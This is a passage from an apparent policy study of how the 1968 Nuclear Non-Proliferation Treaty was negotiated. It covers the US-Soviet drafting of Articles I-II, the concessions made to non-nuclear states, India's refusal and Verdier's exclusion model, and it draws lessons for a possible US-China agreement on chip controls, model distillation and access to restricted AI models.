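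The table below shows how far apart the texts were by applying them to particular arrangements. Its readings of the 1965 drafts follow their wording, and its last column gives the final treaty as Washington understood it.

| Arrangement | American draft | Soviet draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany gets warheads of its own | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| A NATO fleet owns warheads jointly, under an American veto | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
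| Allies help to plan nuclear strategy | Allowed | Probably banned | Allowed |
| American forces keep warheads in West Germany | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| The president releases those warheads to West German pilots in a war | Allowed | Banned | Outside the treaty |
| A European federation inherits British or French weapons | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |

In November the UN General Assembly voted 93 to none, with five abstentions, to ask for a treaty without "loop-holes". Both governments then cited the resolution against each other.

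### From a private text to Article I

The first useful exchange came in the summer of 1966, and both governments could have disowned it. In *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev reproduces the instructions for an American approach to Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet representative in Geneva. Adrian Fisher, the deputy head of the American arms control agency, was to offer a short text that didn't mention groups of states, and to present it as a personal idea that bound nobody. If Roshchin asked about the omission, Fisher was to reply that he wanted to see whether simpler wording could avoid the old difficulties. Roshchin noticed the omission and said the text could not be a basis for negotiation, but called it a step towards the Soviet position.

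On 30 August Fisher's chief, William Foster, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that there would be no treaty unless it banned transfers through groups of states. Foster thought such a treaty could still leave the two-key arrangements and the planning committee alone.

Rusk and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, met in New York on 22 and 24 September. Both sides kept records, which mostly agree. Gromyko asked whether plans for a multilateral force still existed. In the Soviet summary, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), Rusk says that he does not know either, a remark missing from the State Department record. Rusk also said that NATO and the United States had their own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons. He asked the Soviet side to leave this comment off the official record, but the Soviet note-taker wrote it down.

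Both men thought time was short. Rusk said some countries were already "seven months pregnant", and Gromyko noted that India, which had asked for little a year earlier, was now attaching conditions.

At the second meeting, the Americans were willing to ban transfers *through* an alliance, so that no country could use NATO to get its own bomb. Gromyko also wanted to ban transfers *to* an alliance, so that NATO itself could not hold weapons on behalf of its members. Foster admitted that American law already forbade such transfers, so the difficulty was purely political. Naming alliances in the treaty would publicly rule out the MLF just as Erhard was arriving in Washington. Foster preferred wording that named no one and banned transfer "to any recipient whatsoever". Gromyko objected that this seemed to forbid a country to transfer weapons to itself.

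Foster and Roshchin then led a small working group, with George Bunn, the arms control agency's general counsel, on the American side and Timerbaev on the Soviet side. By the end of September they had a text that banned transfers to non-nuclear states individually or together with other members of an alliance. Johnson and his advisers rejected it at Camp David at the start of October. Johnson later wrote that the United States could not take on obligations as though the Atlantic alliance did not exist.

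That left Foster's vaguer phrase, which Bunn credited to the State Department's legal adviser, Leonard Meeker. The phrase covered an alliance without mentioning one, but Johnson reportedly gave it less than one chance in a hundred of satisfying Moscow. Gromyko recommended it to his government on 12 October, the Soviet leadership approved it on 10 November, and by early December the working group had both articles. Article II, which binds the non-nuclear states, nearly mirrors Article I. Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said the text forbade the MLF "without poking the Germans on the nose".

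Timerbaev thinks that Washington moved further, because it had to overcome its own policy and its most important ally in Europe. Alberque, who has worked for NATO on arms control, stresses that Moscow gave up its larger aim of weakening the alliance. Soviet negotiators dropped their bans on "access", on stationing weapons abroad and on training allied troops. The Americans seem to have given up less, since Erhard told Johnson in September that "nobody was expecting a hardware solution any longer", and the US Senate was unlikely to change the law to permit a fleet. The episode shows that a government will trade away a project it has almost abandoned, but it is weaker evidence that a government would give up something it still wanted.

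The two sides were also still competing. The State Department's *Memorandum for President Johnson*, written for his meeting with Gromyko on 10 October, listed worsening the Soviet quarrel with China among the president's objectives.

### The co-chairmen and the blank article

The Geneva disarmament committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union permanently co-chaired, gave the two governments a reason to keep meeting. It had eighteen members, though France never attended. The two delegations agreed on a recommendation and then put it to the other members, who sent amendments back to them. To save time, the Soviet side agreed to negotiate almost entirely in English.

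Bunn and Timerbaev did much of the detailed drafting and made clear what each side would not accept before ministers met. On 9 September 1966, for example, Bunn told a Soviet diplomat in Washington that the United States would reject any treaty that changed NATO's existing arrangements or barred the allies from consulting. Good working relations helped, but they were not enough to win approval for a text that a president disliked, as the rejection at Camp David showed.

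On 24 August 1967 the co-chairmen submitted identical drafts without waiting for agreement on inspection. Articles I and II had hardly changed since December, but Article III, on inspection, was blank because Washington's allies were still arguing over whether the IAEA or their own European agency, Euratom, should inspect their nuclear plants.

Inspections would not have helped much with Article I anyway. Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, recalls that negotiators thought a promise not to transfer weapons would be very hard to verify. He asks how inspectors could have shown, if the treaty had existed in 1964, that Moscow had not given China bomb designs or material before its first test. When Rusk raised verification in 1965, the Soviets replied that the two countries' intelligence services could handle it.

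### What the words left out

West Germany examined the draft more closely than anyone else. The State Department's *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) records a meeting on 13 January at which the West German ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, went through the text phrase by phrase. He said that on a first reading the draft seemed to forbid everything.

He asked whether Moscow could use the word "indirectly" to attack the new planning committee. Foster answered that the word was there mainly to reassure the Soviets. Bunn explained that someone in Geneva had imagined a government leaving a bomb in an unguarded house for another government to collect. Knappstein also asked whether American forces could fit warheads to allied missiles in a crisis short of a declared war, such as Vietnam. Foster said they could, because safety devices would still prevent anyone from using the weapons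 without authority.

American weapons on allied territory caused the least difficulty. The United States held that keeping a warhead in West Germany under American guard was not a transfer. It also held that aircraft and missiles were not nuclear weapons, so the allies could own as many as they liked.

NATO's plans for war were harder to reconcile with the treaty's text. They assumed that the president would release warheads to allied forces once fighting began, which looks very much like a transfer. Rusk told Gromyko on 24 September that the treaty governed peacetime and that in a war "all bets were off", though the treaty has no clause under which it lapses in wartime. According to the State Department record, Gromyko called decisions about war a political matter and set them aside.

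The last gap concerned European unification. The West German government wanted to know whether a future United States of Europe could have nuclear weapons. The Americans replied that a true federation, with its own defence and foreign policy, would automatically inherit the British or French arsenal, so there would be no transfer. A looser European defence community could own missiles but not warheads. Though the question now looks far-fetched, the answer mattered to the West Germans because it meant the treaty did not rule out the nuclear option forever.

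Timerbaev points to another apparently unintended omission. Article II does not forbid non-nuclear states from helping one another build a bomb, even though Norway had already supplied heavy water for Israel's programme. Some governments tried to fix this in 1980, but most did not want to reopen the treaty's text.

### Two readings of one treaty

The United States put its understanding of the treaty in writing. It condensed the West German questions into four, about delivery vehicles, consultation, the stationing of weapons and European federation, and answered each one. The first answer included the general principle that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". Foster gave the answers to Roshchin on 28 April 1967, after the NATO allies had discussed them.

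Washington wanted Moscow not to contradict the answers in public, because a contradiction could have lost it both West German support and the Senate's consent. Accounts of the Soviet response differ. Alberque writes that the Soviet side received the paper without comment. Timerbaev, who was there, reports that Roshchin stated orally on 27 May that the Soviet Union would not be bound by a one-sided interpretation and that the United States alone was responsible for what it told its allies. Foster replied on 2 June that he was not asking for Soviet agreement. Timerbaev's version is more specific and probably right, but the two are compatible on the main point. Moscow objected in private and kept quiet in public, including when Rusk presented the interpretations to the Senate in July 1968.

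Gromyko had warned Rusk in 1966 that a treaty open to rival interpretations would be stillborn. The treaty he ended up with was open to them, but each government knew how the other read it. Each could give its own allies an account that the other would not dispute. Washington told Bonn that nothing in NATO had to change, while Moscow could say that it had shut West Germany out without approving of NATO's arrangements. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) calls this a bilateral agreement on nuclear sharing and credits it with making the treaty possible. It did make the treaty possible, but "agreement" is too strong a word, because one side expressly declined to endorse the understanding.

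West Germany still took a long time to accept the result. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes a coalition so divided that it put off the decision until after the 1969 election. An American diplomat said of the 50 or 60 leading politicians and officials that "there is not one who supports the NPT". Willy Brandt's new government signed the treaty that November.

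The silence between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, partly because the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons on its allies' territory. By the early 1990s Russia had brought all its weapons home, but the United States had not. In 2014 Russia formally charged at a treaty meeting that NATO's nuclear sharing violated Articles I and II. In 2023 Russia began stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus and defended this by pointing to NATO's practice.

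Alberque calls the Russian charge a misreading of the historical record. He is right that Soviet negotiators knew about the arrangements and signed anyway. Selezneva, writing in a Russian collection, says the two governments had merely agreed to disagree, which fits Roshchin's statement better. The Russian case is weak on the stationing of weapons, since Moscow did the same for decades. It is stronger on wartime release, where the American position depends on an exception the treaty does not contain.

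### Chips and distillation

Of the disputes between the United States and China, the one over American controls on AI chip sales is the most likely to hold up an AI agreement, as the dispute over Germany held up the nuclear treaty. In October 2022 the United States barred the export to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

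The United States has since both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the American company Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. It allowed the sales that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and in December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200.

The other dispute is over distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The White House made a similar charge against Chinese firms in April. American officials regard this as theft, but companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, so the dispute is partly about permission.

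In these disputes, Beijing objects that Washington is keeping a dangerous technology from China, whereas Moscow had objected that Washington might give one to Germany. The United States and the Soviet Union both already had the bomb, and the treaty did not require either to give it up. China is the main country to which American policy seeks to deny AI technology, yet any joint effort would need China as a partner.

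Washington would therefore give up more by dropping the contested policy than it did in 1966. Cancelling the MLF gave the Soviet Union no extra warheads, whereas lifting the chip controls would directly strengthen China's AI companies. The controls also have many supporters in Congress, while the MLF had few anywhere by the end. The H20 and H200 decisions show that Washington will bargain over individual chips, but so far it has done so for revenue and wider trade aims, not for Chinese restraint towards third parties.

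A second possibility is to define the ban narrowly enough to avoid the dispute, as the NPT did by banning transfers of warheads but not missiles. An AI agreement could cover only the release or sale to third parties of models with certain dangerous abilities, such as designing a virus, and leave out trade between the two powers. But the line would be less clear than the one between a warhead and an aircraft, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

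The governments could also agree on the narrow point without mentioning chips. Washington would tell Congress that its export controls were unaffected, and Beijing would say that it did not accept them. This would work only if Beijing could tolerate the controls, as Moscow tolerated American warheads in West Germany. It might, since Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington had allowed its sale. That suggests Beijing cares at least as much about ending its dependence on American chips as about getting them.

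Silence would be hard to maintain once enforcement began. The United States watches chip sales to other countries partly because resellers might pass the chips on to China. If the two powers promised to keep advanced chips from third parties, China would be helping to enforce restrictions aimed at itself. Distillation creates the same problem. American companies might want to share their methods of spotting fraudulent accounts to help stop criminals, but doing so would also show Chinese companies how to avoid detection.

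Copying the treaty's language would not settle the distillation dispute either. A ban on transfers like Article I would not cover distillation, because a company whose model someone else distils has not chosen to transfer anything. A promise not to acquire the technology, like Article II, would cover it, but would put China in West Germany's position, which Beijing would almost certainly refuse.

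Each government could more easily promise not to let its companies release any model above an agreed level of danger, however they had obtained its abilities. The United States could go on accusing Chinese firms of theft, much as the superpowers went on opposing each other over Vietnam while they drafted the NPT. But it would have to accept, for this one purpose, that China already has the technology, even though US chip policy is meant to keep China behind.

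## Winning the consent of countries that must go without

By the end of 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on what to forbid, but the ban would achieve little unless many other governments accepted it. Those governments had almost no chance of changing the ban itself, so most bargained over what they would get in return.

### What the non-nuclear states asked for

The August 1967 draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble and had no article on peaceful nuclear explosions. That autumn Mexico proposed articles on both, along with stronger wording on civil nuclear energy.

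The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the Johnson years, which Johnson's presidential library put online in 2025, gives a detailed American account of what followed. On 18 January 1968 the American and Soviet co-chairmen in Geneva submitted a complete draft that included revised versions of the Mexican articles. They had also filled in the blank article on inspection, using wording that let Euratom's members make a joint agreement with the IAEA. A joint draft of 11 March added several Swedish amendments and a British one, but the co-chairmen refused to reopen Articles I and II.

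The table shows what the non-nuclear states had obtained by the time the treaty opened for signature.

| Demand | What they got | What the two powers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear technology | A right to develop it, and a duty on countries able to help to do so (Article IV) | A guaranteed supply of fissile material, which Italy wanted |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | A service from the nuclear-weapon states at a low price (Article V) | The right to develop the explosives themselves, which Brazil and India wanted |
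| Disarmament | Negotiations in good faith (Article VI) | Any list of specific measures |
| A limited commitment | A decision after 25 years on whether to continue, a review after five years, and later reviews if a majority asked (Articles VIII and X) | Automatic reviews every five years, and easier withdrawal |
| Equal inspection | Voluntary American and British offers to open their civil plants | Compulsory inspection of the nuclear-weapon states |
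| Protection from nuclear attack | A Security Council resolution outside the treaty | A binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against them |

In the 1960s, engineers in both superpowers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The co-chairmen would not let other countries develop the explosives, because the same devices could destroy a city. Under Article V, a nuclear-weapon state would carry out the explosion for the country that wanted it and keep control of the device. Ethiopia worried about monopoly prices, and the Americans replied that the article already excluded research costs from the charge. Interest later faded, and no country ever obtained an explosion under the article.

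The two powers conceded least on disarmament. Brazil wanted them to pay the money they saved by disarming into a UN fund for developing countries, India wanted an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, and Spain wanted an obligation to destroy weapons. The American and Soviet co-chairmen refused all three. Article VI stayed vague partly because the two powers also disagreed with each other about what it should say. In May the United States rejected a Soviet proposal that it call for talks on a complete ban on nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal that it mention limits on strategic missiles.

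### From a head count to a vote

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty signed before the non-nuclear states held a planned conference, because Washington expected the conference to make demands that neither power would accept. The non-nuclear states had scheduled it for March 1968, before the General Assembly could take up the treaty. The superpowers could not prevent the conference, but they persuaded its sponsors to wait until August.

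They therefore lobbied almost every country. In a secret telegram, reproduced in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *To the Soviet Representative* (1968), Moscow told its mission in New York to approach the delegations of many small countries, including Barbados, Botswana and the Maldives. In April, an Australian diplomat reported in *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs* (1968) that the Americans had found less opposition than they might have expected.

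This was too optimistic. On 13 May the American and Soviet delegations went over the likely votes together and counted only 60 to 80 supporters among the 124 members. Two days later they decided to work out "cosmetic changes" to win votes. The Latin Americans were the most important group to win over. Mexico had circulated amendments on civil technology, peaceful explosions and disarmament, and Washington feared that accepting any of them would encourage other countries to propose more. When Adrian Fisher of the American arms control agency told the Latin Americans this, the Chilean delegate accused him of "arguments of authority".

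On 23 May the two powers agreed to add a paragraph on the UN Charter to the preamble, revise the article on explosions, and strengthen Article IV so that parties would help one another with equipment and materials as well as information. These changes brought in 20 more sponsors, 13 of them Latin American, and on 12 June the General Assembly commended the treaty by a wide margin.

The four votes against came from Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia. American officials blamed Chinese influence, but many African governments resented American pressure to endorse a treaty that South Africa, which was close to being able to build a bomb, was not prepared to sign. South Africa nevertheless voted in favour, as did Israel and Pakistan, according to the list in the IAEA's bulletin. A vote in favour was not binding. Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and South Africa built several bombs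 before it joined in 1991.

### Protection against nuclear attack

Non-nuclear states wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to attack them with nuclear weapons and to help them if anyone did.

On 19 June the Security Council adopted Resolution 255 by 10 votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining. The Council recognised that it, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons. It also welcomed declarations by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they would help any such state that had joined the treaty. But each of the three could veto action by the Council. According to the American agency's own history, the resolution and declarations "added nothing to existing obligations under the U.N. Charter".

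The superpowers could not agree on a promise not to attack non-nuclear states, mainly because of the American nuclear weapons in West Germany. Moscow would spare only states that had no nuclear weapons on their territory. Washington wanted to spare any non-nuclear state unless it was taking part in an attack with a nuclear power's help. The treaty therefore contains no such promise.

### India's reasons for refusing

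India lost a border war with China in 1962, and two years later China tested a nuclear bomb. India asked for protection before it refused the treaty. *NPT@50*, a study by the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes how the diplomat L. K. Jha visited the major capitals to seek a security guarantee. The nuclear powers preferred to assist only countries that signed the treaty, and to do so through the UN Security Council.

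Two top-secret documents from April 1968 set out India's official reasoning. Haksar (1968) wrote *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, whom he served as secretary. He compared the NPT to the peace treaty with Japan, which India had refused to sign because it considered the treaty unequal. He argued that the world was already split by ideology, alliances and wealth, and that the NPT would add another division. He also objected that it did nothing about the growth of existing arsenals, which Indians called vertical proliferation, that it would hamper civil nuclear energy, and that it imposed inspection only on countries without the bomb.

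Haksar estimated that the superpowers held 320,000 megatons of explosive power in 1963, compared with about 6 megatons used in the whole of the Second World War. He argued that if India signed the treaty, it would help create a false impression of progress. The arms race, he wrote, "must be halted first by those who are feverishly engaged in it". He added that the treaty would not bind China, whose intentions he called obviously hostile.

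Nine days earlier, Azim Husain, an ambassador who had followed the Geneva talks, had been franker in *NPT and Security Assurances* (1968). He admitted that India's stand on vertical proliferation was "purely tactical", since most governments understood the treaty to concern only the spread of weapons to new countries. He also called India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions scientifically untenable. He advised against presenting China as the main reason for refusing the treaty, because the nuclear powers might then offer better guarantees and remove the excuse, and frightened Indians might demand a bomb.

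Husain's note casts doubt on how sincerely India made the argument about vertical proliferation, but it does not refute the argument, and Haksar still told the delegation to give it special emphasis. The note also explains why India did so little to stop the treaty. Husain did not want to offend either superpower, and he thought India might one day need whatever help Resolution 255 could bring against China. Both he and Haksar advised against leading any opposition.

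Washington had tried what its officials called a "hard-sell" approach in February and expected India to sign eventually, once it felt isolated, but India never did.

### Treaty terms, side deals and exclusion

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) uses a model to explain why the treaty was enough for some countries and not for others. The model pairs each country with a rival neighbour. If only one of them has the bomb, it gains z and the other loses z. Building the bomb costs c. If z is greater than c, they face a prisoner's dilemma.

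The superpowers, which the model treats as one player, offer a reward, a, for joining and impose a penalty, d, for staying out. A country joins if

a ≥ z − c − d.

A country needs a larger reward for going without the bomb if its rivalry is more intense, and a smaller one if the bomb is expensive or the penalty for refusing is heavy. A separate penalty deters countries from joining and then cheating, and it has to be heavier if inspectors are likely to miss the cheating.

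A treaty offers every country the same reward, which must satisfy the most demanding country it is meant to attract. Separate deals avoid overpaying the others, but the superpowers have to negotiate each one. Suppose that ten countries need rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each negotiation costs the superpowers 2.5, and each country that joins is worth 9 to them. They could bring in the six least demanding countries in several ways:

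| Approach | Rewards | Negotiation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty generous enough for all six | 36 | 2.5 | 38.5 |
| Six separate deals | 21 | 15 | 36 |
| A treaty for three and separate deals for the other three | 24 | 10 | 34 |

The superpowers give up the least with the combination. Winning over the seventh country would require them to give up 9.5 for a gain of only 9, so they leave it out, along with the last three. They still have a reason to punish these four, because a heavier penalty for staying out reduces the reward that other countries need to join.

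Verdier gives Mexico, which was at peace with its neighbours, as one example of a country for which the treaty alone was enough. South Korea needed more than the treaty, and India stayed out of it.

Verdier tested the model on when countries ratified the NPT between 1968 and 2002. In any given year, a country in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A formal defence commitment from a superpower made ratification 71 per cent more likely. But Latin American members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, ratified more slowly than others. Verdier has no ready explanation for this. The region's own 1967 treaty for a nuclear-free zone may have made the NPT seem less urgent.

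The results support the idea that rivalry kept countries out of the treaty. They are weaker evidence on whether the superpowers gained signatures in exchange for defence commitments, because many of those commitments, including NATO's, were nearly 20 years old when the treaty opened. Punishment was also less reliable than in the model. Verdier himself notes that the Carter administration exempted India from sanctions and the Reagan administration kept giving Pakistan military aid.

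### How each side brought in its allies

South Korea and Taiwan show what a side deal could involve. South Korea gave up its plan to buy a plutonium reprocessing plant from France after the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor South Korea was building, and promised to keep American troops in the country. Verdier reports a similar episode in Taiwan in 1975 and 1976. But Taiwan had ratified the treaty in 1970, and South Korea ratified it in April 1975, during the dispute over the plant. The pressure was at least as important for making these allies keep their promise as for getting them to make it.

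The United States relied more on reassurance with its richer allies. Japan worried about its civil nuclear industry, so American experts went there in November 1967 and explained that the treaty would allow fast-breeder reactors and research on enriching uranium. Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. Australia wanted to know how close to a bomb it could legally come, in case India or Japan left the treaty. The Americans answered that it could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material under inspection, but could not build a prototype. These answers made signing easier because they let both countries keep much of what they would need to build a bomb later.

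West Germany wanted more assurance that NATO would last. The Americans prepared statements reaffirming the alliance's commitments, which appear in a background paper for NATO's 1968 meeting in Reykjavik. Johnson promised at the signing ceremony to honour existing defence treaties. At Bonn's request, the United States also declared that signing would not give East Germany any new diplomatic status. Some American officials wanted to hint to Euratom that future supplies of reactor fuel might depend on its reaching an agreement with the IAEA. The US Atomic Energy Commission insisted on removing the hint because it thought the threat would make an agreement harder to reach.

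Moscow used its own ratification as leverage. Soviet negotiators said privately that they would wait for West Germany to ratify. But Moscow settled for less and ratified on 24 November 1969, four days before West Germany signed.

Most of the Soviet Union's allies needed little persuasion because they had Soviet protection and feared a West German bomb. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland signed the treaty on the first day. So did East Germany, which many Western countries still refused to recognise.

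Romania was the exception. It wanted firmer commitments on disarmament and security, and Soviet pressure at two Warsaw Pact meetings in early 1968 did not change its position. In March, when a Romanian deputy foreign minister visited Washington at his government's request, American officials also lobbied him to support the text they shared with Moscow. He was not persuaded, and Romania publicly proposed its amendments in Geneva. It then decided not to delay the treaty and signed on 1 July with 61 other countries.

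### Collusion and the promise to disarm

China denounced the January draft as a landmark in anti-Chinese collusion. France also disliked the arrangement but promised to behave as if it had signed. According to an American telegram, President de Gaulle was obsessed with avoiding anything that resembled Yalta, the 1945 conference where he believed others had decided Europe's future without France. Brazil's foreign minister accused the superpowers of trying to deny developing countries an independent technology.

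The critics were right about how the superpowers negotiated. The two delegations rejected amendments together, counted votes together and hurried the treaty through before the non-nuclear states could meet. But the treaty could still be worth signing for those states. Nigeria disliked parts of it but concluded that it was the best treaty available and that African states should sign it to keep nuclear weapons out of Africa. This fits Coe and Vaynman's view that most countries would forgo the bomb if their neighbours did. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) notes that American intelligence had once warned of as many as 15 countries with reasons to build nuclear weapons, and that only five more built them after the treaty. It is debatable how much of this was due to the treaty.

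Verdier's claim that the United States and the Soviet Union never delivered on disarmament is too harsh. Johnson used the signing ceremony to announce talks on limiting strategic weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them, but they began in 1969 and produced the first limits in 1972. After the Cold War, both arsenals fell by more than four-fifths from their peaks. The complaint is stronger if Article VI is read as a promise about results, since it refers to ending the arms race "at an early date" and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for another 18 years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that nuclear-armed states are now investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

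The non-nuclear states' one strong source of leverage was the 1995 decision on whether the treaty would continue, for which the nuclear powers needed a majority. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for new but non-binding commitments on disarmament, and since then the nuclear powers have not needed anyone's vote to keep the treaty in force.

Frustration with Article VI led many non-nuclear states to write a treaty of their own. In 2017, 122 of them adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everybody. No nuclear-armed state has joined. *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee* states that India took no part in the negotiations and is not bound by the result. India had objected in 1968 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty treated countries unequally, but by 2017 it had nuclear weapons of its own and did not want a ban that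 applied equally to all countries.

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and the last three conferences ended without an agreed final document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied.

The NPT review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 broke down over Iran. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The chairman then asked for agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham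 House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Disarmament did not cause the breakdown, but the nuclear powers again acted together on it. The United States and China accused each other over their arsenals during the conference, but Flatoff and Kimball found that all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to cut specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of what was cut, including a successor to New START, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the nuclear powers afterwards that they were wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

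Most of these countries have kept to the treaty so far. By the time of the conference, only North Korea had announced that it was leaving. The broken expectations may do more damage when the nuclear powers ask for something new, such as stricter inspections.

### What excluded countries could get in an AI agreement

The United States and China could keep a dangerous AI model from most countries without their consent, because the developer would only have to withhold it. But other governments would have to agree to stop companies on their territory from training or publishing an equivalent model, and to stop anyone there from running stolen copies. France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all have developers of large models.

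Verdier's analysis suggests that a single offer would not suit every country. A country without such developers would give up little and might settle for good access to foreign models. France would probably want something extra, such as more chips or a say in which capabilities are considered dangerous. Some governments may consider an independent AI industry so important to their security that they would refuse any offer.

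Article V failed for nuclear explosions, but it is a better model for AI. A vaccine laboratory in Kenya could use a powerful biological model on the developer's servers, where the developer would screen the laboratory's requests and keep the weights. The two powers could also promise to leave the cost of training out of the price, as Article V did with the cost of research. People already buy this kind of service, which was not the case for nuclear excavation.

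The two powers could also offer protection of more practical value than Resolution 255. If a restricted model finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker can repair it for all users, including those in countries without the model. Hospitals, banks and power companies in those countries would need help installing the repairs quickly. The powers could also offer computing time for research and public services, although some recipients might use it to train a restricted model of their own.

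If a country uses AI on someone else's servers, the owner can cut off its access. Belgium raised the same worry about reactor fuel in 1968, when it asked for assurances that supplies would continue if the inspection talks failed. The excluded countries would therefore want a guarantee of access that would survive a political quarrel, but the sudden changes in American chip policy since 2022 would make such a guarantee harder to believe.

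Most governments say they want the ability to develop AI as well as permission to use it. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution, sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping countries build AI capacity. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, takes up this concern in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by Kyle Chan and other participants. Qi supports American–Chinese cooperation if it deals with specific problems, proceeds in small steps and is compatible with development. He warns that broad restrictions could widen technological gaps and raise barriers for countries that start late, and he asks for "global capacity-building, not technological exclusion".

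His conditions would allow a ban on releasing models that can help design a virus, for example, but not a general limit on how capable other countries' models may be. Qi is a Chinese scholar writing about the developing world, so his essay is better evidence of what Beijing could accept than of what Kenya or Brazil would accept.

Any restriction by the two leading AI powers would draw accusations of monopoly, and Chinese state media already accuse the United States alone of seeking one. Global Times' *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026), a 22 July editorial, responds to a New York Times commentary that said Washington treats advanced AI like nuclear weapons and Beijing treats it more like nuclear energy. The editorial accuses Washington of seeking security through technological monopoly. It presents Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 as a public good and argues that wider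 participation and scrutiny manage the risks better than an "iron curtain" around the technology.

The editorial's preferred comparison, with nuclear energy, supports free release less than it suggests, because under the NPT countries share nuclear energy on condition of inspection. The editorial also credits international standards and safety regulation with making nuclear power usable, and says that China does not deny the risks of AI. Beijing could consistently favour sharing most models while withholding a few. It would find it harder to explain why it had joined Washington in deciding which models to withhold, since it denounced the superpowers for much the same thing in 1968.

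The charge would also have more substance than it did then. The nuclear-weapon states did not sell bombs, but American and Chinese companies could earn a great deal from a capability that nobody else was allowed to offer. Commercial fairness was already a concern in 1968, when Switzerland and West Germany wanted the nuclear powers to accept inspection so that the nuclear powers' industries would not have an advantage. The two AI powers could answer part of the objection by applying the same tests and inspections to their own developers as to everyone else's. They could also require their developers to offer any licensed use of a restricted model on equal terms at home and abroad.

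Article VI shows the danger of promising too much. If Washington and Beijing intend to go on racing, a vague promise to negotiate limits on their own AI might win some signatures, but other countries would resent them for decades for not keeping it. A time limit on the restrictions would be easier to honour. The NPT's initial term of twenty-five years would be far too long for a technology that changes every few months, and many restrictions would lose their purpose once defences had improved or similar models were available elsewhere. A restriction that lapsed after two years unless most of the excluded countries voted to renew it would give them the kind of leverage that the NPT's non-nuclear members gave up in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

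## Controlling nuclear exports and checking how materials are used

A government could sign the treaty and then break it in secret, or stay out and buy what it needed abroad. Article III addresses both risks by requiring safeguards on nuclear material in non-nuclear member countries and on exports to non-nuclear countries outside the treaty.

### Who would inspect West Germany

The Soviet draft treaty of 1965 had no article on inspection. Under the American draft, countries would only have had to cooperate in applying IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards. "Equivalent" meant Euratom, the nuclear agency of Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany, whose own inspectors checked its members' plants. In 1966 the Soviet Union began to support compulsory IAEA inspection, provided that it was exempt. It objected to Euratom because West Germany and its allies would be inspecting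 themselves.

According to Timerbaev, Euratom's founders had kept outside inspectors away partly because they feared industrial espionage. West Germany and Italy also disliked the idea of Soviet citizens inspecting their plants for the IAEA. Bunn adds that the two countries were unsure whether they wanted to give up the right to nuclear weapons permanently.

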